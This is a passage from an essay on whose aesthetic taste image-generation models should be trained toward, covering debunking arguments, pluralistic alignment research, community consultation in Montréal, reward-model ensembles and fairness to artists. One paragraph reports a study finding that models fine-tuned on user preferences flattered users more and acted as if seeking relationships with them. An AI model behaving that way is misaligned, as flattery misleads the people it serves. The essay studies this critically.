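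Contesi, Terrone and colleagues, in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*, reply that philosophers already knew people would say this. Philosophers are puzzled that the same people then argue about films, follow critics and dismiss some opinions as ridiculous. A survey of stated beliefs doesn't reveal everything that guides people's behavior. For example, someone can sincerely reject racism and still pass over job applicants with names that sound Black.

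That is a fair criticism, but the behavior has other explanations. Cova and colleagues suggest that people who argue about a film may be trying to change each other's feelings rather than establish a fact. And "good taste" may just mean preferences that reveal traits people admire, such as intelligence. In Goffin and Cova's study of guilty pleasures, people's guilt depended on what they thought their enjoyment revealed about them, not on how bad they thought the work was.

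A developer can't defend a single standard of beauty by saying that the public already believes in one. A training pipeline that treats unusual preferences as errors goes against what most people say about disagreements over beauty. Most people could be wrong, though, so the survey can't show whether there are right answers about beauty.

### Does a privileged origin discredit a taste?

Bourdieu's finding that taste varies with schooling and family background can make expert judgment look like mere class habit. This is a debunking argument, which tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. Applied to designers who prefer sparse posters, it could go like this:

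1. These designers prefer sparse posters because of their upbringing and schooling.
2. Their upbringing and schooling would have given them this preference whether or not sparse posters were better.
3. If people would have made a judgment whether or not it was true, the fact that they make it is no evidence for it.
4. Therefore, these designers' preference is no evidence that sparse posters are better.

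Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses similar arguments about how evolution might have given people certain moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true.

Bourdieu's survey supports only something like the first premise. The second needs separate evidence, because social origins don't always make a judgment unreliable. Children learn arithmetic at school, and those from well-off homes may be taught it better, but the teachers wouldn't have taught that 7 + 5 = 12 if it were false. In *Don Quixote*, Sancho boasts that good judgment in wine runs in his family. That explains where his relatives' ability came from, and the key shows that it was real.

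To support the second premise, a critic would have to show that the preference depends on something other than how the posters look. For example, designers might give up a style as soon as discount stores start to copy it, even though the original posters haven't changed. Snobbery would explain that better than sharper perception would, although the designers might also be tired of seeing the style everywhere.

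The public's taste also has social origins in families, schools, advertising and whatever websites put at the top of the page. If social origins discredited the designers' preference, they would discredit the public's too, so the argument gives a developer no reason to switch from one group to the other.

It also assumes that sparse posters could really be better or worse. If there is no truth about this, the second premise makes no sense, and neither does the complaint that designers have missed the truth. Critics would still have the simpler complaint that it is unfair for one social group's preferences to shape a tool that everybody uses, even if that group has excellent taste.

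A weaker version of the debunking argument is more useful. If six designers who all prefer sparse posters went to the same school, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had different backgrounds. A developer should give such a panel less weight, but not ignore it.

### The value of judging for oneself

Even if experts are the best judges, Nguyen's *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* gives a reason why other people shouldn't let experts do all their judging for them. Nguyen imagines Brandon, an art lover who follows an audio tour around every museum. He looks where the tour tells him to and accepts its verdict only after seeing the relevant qualities for himself. His judgments are reliable, but he never decides what to look at or works out his own interpretation.

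Nguyen thinks that Brandon is missing much of the value of art. People take pills on a doctor's word because they want the right result, whereas judging art is more like playing a game, in which players try to win but most of the value is in playing. People likewise try to judge a painting correctly, but the point is the looking and thinking that this requires, and someone who adopts an expert's verdict skips both.

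This is an argument for giving users real choices, such as four quite different drafts of a poster instead of the one experts consider best. It doesn't apply to every user of an image model, because someone who needs a flyer by Friday may be glad to leave the design to somebody else.

Guo and colleagues criticize reward models using another of Nguyen's ideas, value capture, in which a simple measure replaces a rich value in people's decisions. For example, someone who wants to be healthy may end up caring mainly about a daily step count. Guo and colleagues argue that a developer who trains on a single aesthetic score has similarly changed the goal from beautiful images to high-scoring ones.

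Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, goes further and questions whether AI should fully share human taste. She points out that the usual aim of aligning AI with human values covers aesthetic values as well as moral ones, but she thinks we wouldn't want complete alignment in aesthetics. AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Alice Helliwell* explains the idea that future AI might create aesthetic value by challenging people's tastes instead of copying them.

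A model can challenge people's tastes and still do what they ask. If it makes a strange picture for someone who wants a surprise, it departs from common taste but gives its user what they want. The same picture would fail someone who asked for a plain wedding invitation. Helliwell's argument is therefore a better reason to let a model break with popular taste than to let it override its user.

### Whose taste should be the default?

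Developers still have to choose a default style for requests that don't specify one. They could defer to experts, who notice flaws that other people miss. Experts have also seen so many posters that they may tire sooner of clichés that users will eventually tire of too.

The main objection is Hume's own point that expertise gives no basis for choosing between innocent preferences, such as those for plain or ornate work. A defender can reply that the model has to use some style, and that an expert's choice is as good as anyone's if the user can easily change it. This reply is good for a model like Nano Banana, which follows unusual requests, but poor for DanceFlux, which often doesn't follow them.

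Another option is to defer to the people the model affects. Zhi-Xuan and Carroll (2024) argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by everyone with a relevant stake. For a festival poster, those with a stake could include the organizer, the people who will walk past it, and perhaps the designers who would otherwise have made it.

These people won't all like the same posters, and an average of their tastes could produce something none of them loves. Their preferences may also partly reflect the models they already use. The best reply is that they could negotiate rules instead of a style. People who disagree about gradients could still agree that a model should make an ugly picture when someone asks for one. Guo and colleagues argue that users lose the chance to resist a developer's taste when the model won't make anything else. A rule like this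 would protect that chance, but it wouldn't settle what the model should make when the user doesn't specify a style.

The remaining option is for each developer to choose a distinctive style openly and rely on competitors to offer others. This avoids the blandness that can come from averaging tastes. *It's Her Factory* criticizes AI executives' current enthusiasm for taste because this enthusiasm keeps the authority Kant gave to judgments of taste without claiming that everyone should agree. On this view, an executive's private preference becomes everyone else's instruction. Such a developer could reply that nobody has to agree, since people who dislike the style can use another model.

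That reply works only if another model offers what they like, which may not happen in a market with few suppliers. Suppose 60% of users want gloss, 25% want collage and 15% want sparse typography. Each developer offers one style, developers with the same style split its users equally, and users go without if nobody offers the style they want. The first developer chooses gloss. A second would get 30% of all users with gloss and 25% with collage, so it also chooses gloss. A third would get only 20% with gloss, so it chooses collage. Sparse typography doesn't become the best choice until a fifth or sixth developer arrives.

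Variety takes longer to appear if people settle for whatever is available. If three developers all offered gloss, each would get a third of the users. One that switched to collage would get the 25% who want it and a third of the 15% whom nobody serves, or 30% in total. So no developer would gain users by switching until there were four of them.

These percentages are invented, and a real developer can offer more than one style. If collage lovers would otherwise use no model at all, a developer who already serves the gloss lovers could gain another 25% of users by adding collage. Even a market with few suppliers can then offer many styles. But if collage lovers already settle for a dominant developer's gloss, that developer would gain no new users by adding collage and would have little reason to pay for it.

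Having many developers doesn't guarantee variety, because they may take their reference images from other companies' generators, as Adv-GRPO and *FAIL* did. If dozens of developers used the same few generators, users could choose among dozens of models and still get similar posters. Researchers could measure how much choice people have by giving every model the same prompts, which don't specify a style, and comparing the styles of the results.

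## What would a pluralistic choice of reference data require?

If no group's taste has a clear claim to be the standard, a developer can try to serve several tastes instead of averaging them into one. Researchers call this approach pluralistic alignment, a term that also covers serving people with differing values. Most of their work concerns opinions and values in text, so applying it to posters and stories takes some guesswork.

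### Three ways to serve several tastes

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes three things a pluralistic model could do. It could present the whole range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable). It could faithfully adopt a perspective someone specifies (steerable pluralism). Or it could give each answer as often as a particular population would (distributional pluralism).

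These aims lead to quite different festival posters. Suppose again that 60% of users want gloss, 25% want collage and 15% want sparse typography. A model that matches this population makes a glossy poster for 60% of requests, whoever is asking. The chance that a user gets the style they want is 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15², or 44.5%. A model that always made glossy posters would raise that chance to 60%. Matching the population keeps posters varied overall, but fewer users who ask for a single poster get the style they want.

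Offering a range works better for that person. If the model shows one poster in each style, everybody can find the right one. But the developer must plan the range, because four posters drawn at random in the population's proportions would include at least one sparse one only 48% of the time (1 − 0.85⁴).

Offering a range also works for short prose, since a writer can skim four opening paragraphs and pick one. Few people want to read four versions of a novel, so steering is more practical for long works, but it helps only people who can describe or show what they like.

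*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small language model to give a range of views, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers. Merging makes sense for opinions because a summary of three views can be informative, but a blend of three posters would more likely be a compromise that nobody loves.

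Someone also has to decide what counts as a reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues point out that expert panels are hard to scale up for this. A strict panel judging posters might rule out barely legible lettering.

### Name the people the model is for

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works and argues that developers can't show that a model is pluralistic until they say whose preferences define success. In its example, two equally large groups choose between A and B, with 80% of one group and 20% of the other choosing A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts the overall 50–50 split.

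The reference data for an image model could represent the taste of its current users, people who might use it if it served them better, or everyone who sees its pictures. Current users are the easiest to survey, but if the model makes only glossy posters, some people who wanted photocopied flyers will already have left, and the survey will understate the demand for flyers. The choice is clearer when a city uses AI pictures to consult people about a new square, since the square is for the city's residents.

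Only 29 works in the review had both a clear pluralistic aim and a specific human population to test it against. None of the 29 tested whether a model covered the range of views within a particular country or subgroup. This is a significant gap for taste, where offering a range of views seems especially useful.

### Judges and works from within each tradition

The best evidence on how recruiting a broader range of people changes the results comes from conversations with language models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries rate answers from 21 models. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia.

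The researchers also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white people in the US sample tended to choose models that suited the population as a whole better but suited people who weren't white worse. An overall average would have hidden the worse result for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's favorite when it appeared beside three others.

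PRISM's participants came from many countries but were less diverse than that suggests. They all spoke English and worked through an online platform, and the sample leans white, Western and educated.

A varied panel also needs a varied set of answers to judge. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers selected to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same questions in English, nearly all of them leaned toward secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. When models generated four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included any that reflected traditional values.

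Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering someone an apple or a banana when they want a mamey, a tropical fruit. Similarly, annotators choosing among four glossy posters can't record a preference for a photocopied flyer, no matter how carefully a developer recruited them.

To address this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They then tried to train models toward particular values, with an AI judge choosing the preferred answers. When the candidate answers came independently from one model, or even from 21, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time. With deliberately varied answers from a single model, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The same AI judge graded the results, so the test shows that models can learn different preferences from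 varied candidates, but not whether people would like the resulting models.

This method alone isn't enough for images, because a model can't easily produce a style that earlier filtering removed from its training data, so some of the examples have to be works that people made. In the earlier example of two photographic traditions, taking the top 2% of each separately would remove the imbalance that a single cutoff created. But if the same predictor did the ranking, it might give the highest scores to the photographs from the second tradition that looked most like the first, so people who know each tradition should do the ranking.

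### What thirty organizations in Montréal did

*The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis (Mushkani, 2026), describes an unusually thorough attempt to choose reference data pluralistically for images. The project, LIVS, adapted an image generator to show public spaces that residents of Montréal would find inclusive. Its team contacted 100 community organizations, including disability groups and youth networks, and worked with 30 of them over two years.

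Residents proposed 634 ideas about what makes a public space inclusive. Together with the researchers, they narrowed these to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. They chose the criteria by importance and local relevance, not just by how often people mentioned them. This can protect a need that matters greatly to a few people, such as a ramp.

Participants also wrote 440 prompts, and GPT-4 produced another 2,910. People gave fewer neutral answers when they compared images made from the participants' prompts. Mushkani suggests that generic prompts lead to similar-looking scenes, which give people little reason to prefer one over another.

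The main comparisons came from only 18 people, so the training data reflects far fewer tastes than the consultation did. A developer could hold the same kind of consultation for festival posters by asking concert organizers, sign painters and regular concertgoers what matters to them before writing any rating criteria.

### Can AI stand in for missing judges?

Recruiting people takes time, so a developer might want to simulate those who are hard to reach. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) created AI agents with varied profiles and weighted them so that their combined answers matched real survey results, at a cost of about 80 cents per survey. On a survey of values in different countries, using varied agents mattered more on average than using agents from the place being surveyed, though local agents helped on questions where cultures differed. But the method needs real people's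 answers to set the weights, and predicting survey opinions isn't the same as predicting reactions to a picture.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested simulation on individuals in *PRISM-X*. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years and had GPT-4o play each of them in the same experiment. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the models, but they predicted individual choices much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow, and they were far more alike than the real participants. Simulation could therefore help a developer try out a questionnaire, but it would be a poor way to learn about unusual tastes.

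### Consent and pay

The three collections behind the LAION predictor differed in whether people had agreed to take part. According to Taylor and colleagues, members of the photography contest site behind AVA did not consent to the use of their photographs or votes. The people who rated LAION-Logos probably knew what their ratings were for, but the images' creators hadn't agreed to the use of their work. Only SAC had consent for both the images and the ratings.

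Consent should cover the particular use. A photographer might let researchers study a picture but not let a company train a generator that imitates it. Developers should also tell artists, before they agree, that deleting a work from a reference set doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

Ratings can be fairly cheap. At £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, PRISM's 1,500 participants would have earned about £15,750 in total. Zhang and colleagues paid much more for Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries as their survey. Hourly rates ranged from $28 to $90, depending on education and country. Varying pay by country can buy more ratings for the same budget, but it means paying people differently for the same judgment.

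Even well-paid raters normally get nothing more if the model succeeds. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of participation "thin" because the people whose feedback makes the models work don't usually share in the profits.

### Keep each person's answers

A developer should keep each annotator's choices under a pseudonym, along with any background details the person agrees to share. Vote totals alone don't show which preferences the same person holds. Suppose half the annotators prefer collage to gloss, and half prefer crowded layouts to sparse ones. The people who like collage could be exactly the people who like crowded layouts, or exactly those who like sparse ones. The totals would be the same, but collage lovers would want crowded posters in the first case and sparse posters in the second.

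Community Alignment has more of this information than PRISM does. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much annotators disagreed. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

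Detailed backgrounds can identify people, especially in small groups. If a record describes an elderly wheelchair user from a particular village, one more fact might be enough to identify the person. A developer should therefore collect only the details that the later tests require.

Developers can still discard disagreement during training, as happened in LIVS. Annotators compared two images on three criteria at a time and could say they had no preference. But the training method needed one winner per pair, so LIVS chose the image that won on the majority of the criteria. An image that won on comfort and invitingness but lost on accessibility counted as better.

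Residents then made 2,100 new comparisons between the fine-tuned model and the original. They had no preference in 1,100, more than half. In the other 1,000, they preferred the fine-tuned model 700 times (70%) and the original 300 times. The fine-tuned model's images often showed clearer walkways and seating, but they didn't consistently include ramps or tactile paving. Letting the majority of criteria decide could have contributed to these omissions, although the generator may also just be bad at drawing ramps.

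### Several reference sets with plain labels

Taylor and colleagues recommend measures with an explicitly stated target, such as photorealism or closeness to a particular visual culture, rather than a better universal score to replace the LAION predictor. AVA is a partial example, because its creators grouped some photographs into 14 styles, including motion blur and long exposure. A developer could likewise build separate sets of punk flyers, Swiss typographic posters and hand-painted film posters, instead of one set called "good design".

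Using several sets needn't require a very large number of works, since Adv-GRPO worked about as well with 200 reference images as with 1,000. Each set could also have its own craft rules. Smudged ink is a fault on a corporate poster but normal on a flyer, though misspelling the band's name is a fault on almost any poster.

The documentation for each set should let an outsider work out whose taste it contains:

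- who chose the works, how the developer found them and what it paid them
- where the works came from and what uses their makers agreed to
- which automatic filters removed works before anyone saw them
- what instructions the judges had, how often they disagreed and some of what they rejected

Rejected works are useful because readers can't tell from the chosen ones alone whether the judges disliked flyers or never saw any. Companies may be reluctant to publish all this because, as Taylor and colleagues note, a firm that advertises its model as the best has little reason to admit that it suits some tastes better than others.

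### Training on more than one standard

Developers can use such data in several ways, which treat an uncommon taste very differently:

| Method | What it needs | What happens to an uncommon taste |
|---|---|---|
| Separate or conditioned reward models | Ratings linked to people or groups | It gets its own scores, if there are enough ratings |
| Calibrated ensemble | Several votes on each pair | It gets a share of the reward models |
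| Max-min objective | Results for named groups | It decides the outcome if its group is the worst served |
| Diversity reward | A measure of how different images look | It may appear, but nothing guarantees it |
| Style references | An example from the user | The user can ask for it directly |
| Community criteria, as in LIVS | Comparisons on each criterion | It can lose to a majority of the criteria |
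| Cultural reward model | Comparisons of images for different countries | It competes with other tastes for one score |

A separate reward model for every group would need a lot of data. A conditioned model is more economical because it learns from everyone's ratings but adjusts its output for each person. The version in *PRISM-X* gives each person a code:

e = V × w

Here V is a set of components that everyone shares, and w is one person's weights on them. For posters, someone's code might give a large weight to a "collage" component and a small weight to a "gloss" component, though the components a model learns may not have such clear meanings. People who have given few ratings benefit because the model also learns the shared components from everyone else's ratings. New users get a generic code until they have given some ratings.

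In the experiment with 530 returning participants, each person talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. One was the original, one had a written profile of the person in its instructions, one was fine-tuned on all the PRISM ratings, and one was fine-tuned the same way but also learned personal codes. People preferred both fine-tuned versions to the original and the profile version, but the personal codes added surprisingly little to training on everyone's ratings.

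One explanation is that the participants wanted similar things from a chatbot. Another is that each person had given too few ratings, or had changed their mind in two years. Personal codes might help more with images, where much of people's taste is private.

Kirk and colleagues also found drawbacks to giving people what they preferred, as the fine-tuned models flattered users more and behaved more as if they wanted a relationship with them. An image model trained on each user's quick choices might similarly learn to produce whatever catches that person's eye.

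### An ensemble that splits the way people do

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models to split the way annotators do, without sorting people into groups. If 70% of annotators prefer a glossy poster to a flyer, reward models with 70% of the total weight should prefer the poster too. The developer then uses each reward model to train a separate version of the generator, and can show users one output from each version, let them choose a version, or pick one at random for each request.

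The number of reward models can be small for the same reason that a poll doesn't need to ask everyone. Suppose a developer picks k annotators at random and has a reward model that perfectly imitates each of them. If a share p of the whole population prefers the glossy poster, the variance of the share among the k models is

p × (1 − p)/k

This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 models would have a typical error of no more than 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that small ensembles of this kind exist even for large populations. Finding a perfect one can take impractically long to compute, so they build an approximate one by adding reward models one at a time, each trained to reduce the remaining error.

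The method works without records of who cast which vote, but without them it can miss which preferences go together. In the example with collage and crowded layouts, an ensemble could match both vote totals and still pair collage with the wrong layout. It might then offer a poster that half of its intended audience would dislike. Records of individual choices would help prevent this.

The paper also shows that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with most people without greatly harming the overall match. That is reassuring if such a model favors something dangerous, but with posters, a model may be removed just because it scores photocopied flyers highly.

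### Variety, style references and culture

Krea's diversity reward needs no information about people's tastes. It applies to the prompt expander and uses a general vision model to compare the resulting images. Four posters, one each of a guitar, a crowd, a sunset and a dancer, might therefore count as varied even if all four were glossy. A better prompt also can't produce a style that the image model never learned.

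Style references are a more direct solution. Users of Krea 2 can supply one or more images, set how strongly each affects the result and mix several styles by weight. This allows steerable pluralism without guessing the user's nationality or age. The main difficulty is separating style from content. Lee and colleagues report that objects from the reference image often leaked into the new picture, so they developed a training method to reduce this. Users also need an example of what they want, which is easy for a designer with a folder of old posters but harder for someone making a first flyer.

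Some expectations are so familiar that users wouldn't think to mention them. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model to detect details such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. Their data covers ten countries, including India, Iran, Brazil and Poland. In 83.5% of cases, the model picked the image that people had scored as the better cultural fit, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o. They divided 3,323 pairs into training and test sets, so the result is presumably based on about 500 test pairs.

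This kind of model is good for catching a fork where most people would expect chopsticks. It is less suited to taste because it gives each image a single score, so two Iranian couples who want very different wedding pictures would get the same standard. Chang and Chen also removed about 9% of the image pairs because people scored the two images similarly, which they say often reflects ambiguous cultural preferences.

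### The average or the worst-served group

Once a developer has several candidate models, it should test each of them separately with every group it means to serve. Suppose three groups make up 70%, 20% and 10% of users, and the developer measures what share of each is satisfied with two models:

| | Share of users | Satisfied with model 1 | Satisfied with model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 78% | 70% |
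| Group B | 20% | 55% | 66% |
| Group C | 10% | 40% | 62% |
| Weighted average | | 69.6% | 68.4% |
| Worst-served group | | 40% | 62% |

A developer who goes by the average picks model 1. One who follows a max-min rule picks the model with the best result for its worst-served group, which is model 2. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2024 method, MaxMin-RLHF, that builds this idea into training.

Switching 1,000 users from model 1 to model 2 would satisfy 56 fewer people in group A, 22 more in group B and 22 more in group C, a net loss of 12. Many people would accept that loss to avoid leaving most of group C dissatisfied, but the numbers can't show that they should.

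The max-min rule can also give too much weight to a group that dislikes almost everything. If two models satisfied 20% and 21% of that group, the rule would choose the second even if every other group much preferred the first. A developer could instead require a minimum of, say, 60% in every group and then choose the model with the highest average among those that pass. Between models 1 and 2, this picks model 2, but a minimum of 35% would pick model 1.

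Offering both models would be better still. If each group could use the model it liked more, 78% of group A, 66% of group B and 62% of group C would be satisfied, for an average of 74%. That average is higher than either model achieves alone, and the worst-served group would do as well as it does under model 2.

The gain depends on matching people to the right model. If the developer guesses which model suits each person, and mistakes are equally common in every group, the guesses have to be right more than 56% of the time to beat giving everyone model 1. Nationality might not be a good enough clue. Letting people try both models would probably work better, and in *PRISM-X*, participants liked personalization more when they were asked for their preferences than when their preferences were inferred from demographics or old chats.

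### Who draws the groups?

The max-min rule's choice depends on how the developer groups people. Suppose group A contains an overlooked subgroup that makes up 10% of all users, and 80% of its members are satisfied with model 1 but only 30% with model 2. The rest of the table can stay the same, but once the developer counts this subgroup separately, the worst result is 40% for model 1 and 30% for model 2, so the rule now picks model 1.

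No statistical test can decide which of these divisions is fair, and people who care about the result may push for whichever one favors them. Asking community organizations to help, as the Montréal project did, makes the choice less arbitrary but gives more influence to people who belong to organizations. Two LIVS annotators who joined after the workshops on criteria showed no clear preference for the fine-tuned model, unlike most of the others. Two people are too few to prove anything, but we would expect this result if the criteria suited the people who helped write them.

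Labels can also hide variety within a group. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model toward a broad label can produce a stereotype. A request for "a Mexican poster" might always produce skulls and bright paper banners, although Mexico also has many minimalist designers. A reference set labeled "Mexican" could make the problem worse if one curator chose all the examples.

Wu and Bodhwani sensibly suggest using such labels to define and check the population rather than to assume what its members think. A developer could test whether people in Mexico City get the posters they ask for without adding skulls to anyone's poster because of their location. For the same reason, "posters chosen by five Oaxacan printmakers in 2026" would be a more accurate label for a set than "Mexican design".

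### Small groups give noisy results

Finer groups are more informative but contain fewer people. A random sample of 250 users would include about 25 from group C in the example. If 25 people rated each model, chance could shift the 22-point difference between the models by about 27 points either way. With 100 people per model, it could shift the difference by about 14 points. The developer therefore needs to recruit extra people from small groups, then weight the results when calculating an overall average.

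The max-min rule makes noise more of a problem because it depends on the lowest result. Suppose 60% of the people in each of ten groups are satisfied, and a developer tests 25 people from each group. By chance, the lowest of the ten results would be about 45% on average. The developer might then spend months fixing a problem that doesn't exist. Testing 400 people from each group would raise the expected lowest result to about 56%.

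Even 100 people may be too few to rank many similar models. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of that size from PRISM, the top ten models were nearly tied. A developer with little data on a group could combine it with similar groups, collect more ratings from each person or report that the result is uncertain. It shouldn't drop the group, since a lack of data doesn't mean its members are satisfied.

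### When inclusion takes advantage of artists

Adding neglected work to a reference set can harm the people who made it. Taylor and colleagues point out that independent artists and photographers, whose sites supplied many of the top-scoring LAION images, have lost jobs to image generators. Their high scores made their pictures more likely to be used to train the models that compete with them.

The same could happen to a town known for its woodcut posters. If a developer collects 200 of them, its model might make passable imitations for customers who used to pay the printmakers. Users elsewhere would have more choice, and people who love woodcuts could get something like them from the model, but the printmakers would bear most of the losses.

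Payment reduces this unfairness, especially if the artists get a share of the income instead of a single fee. A developer could also pay the printmakers to judge the model's images without training it on their prints. That would teach the model less about woodcuts, but their ratings would still improve its imitations, so they should be able to refuse this too.

A tradition may also belong to more people than any developer can ask. One printmaker can license her own posters, but she can't consent for everyone else who uses the same patterns. If most of the others object, the developer could leave the woodcuts out and say so in its documentation. The model would then make worse posters in that style, which would give people who want one a reason to hire a printmaker.
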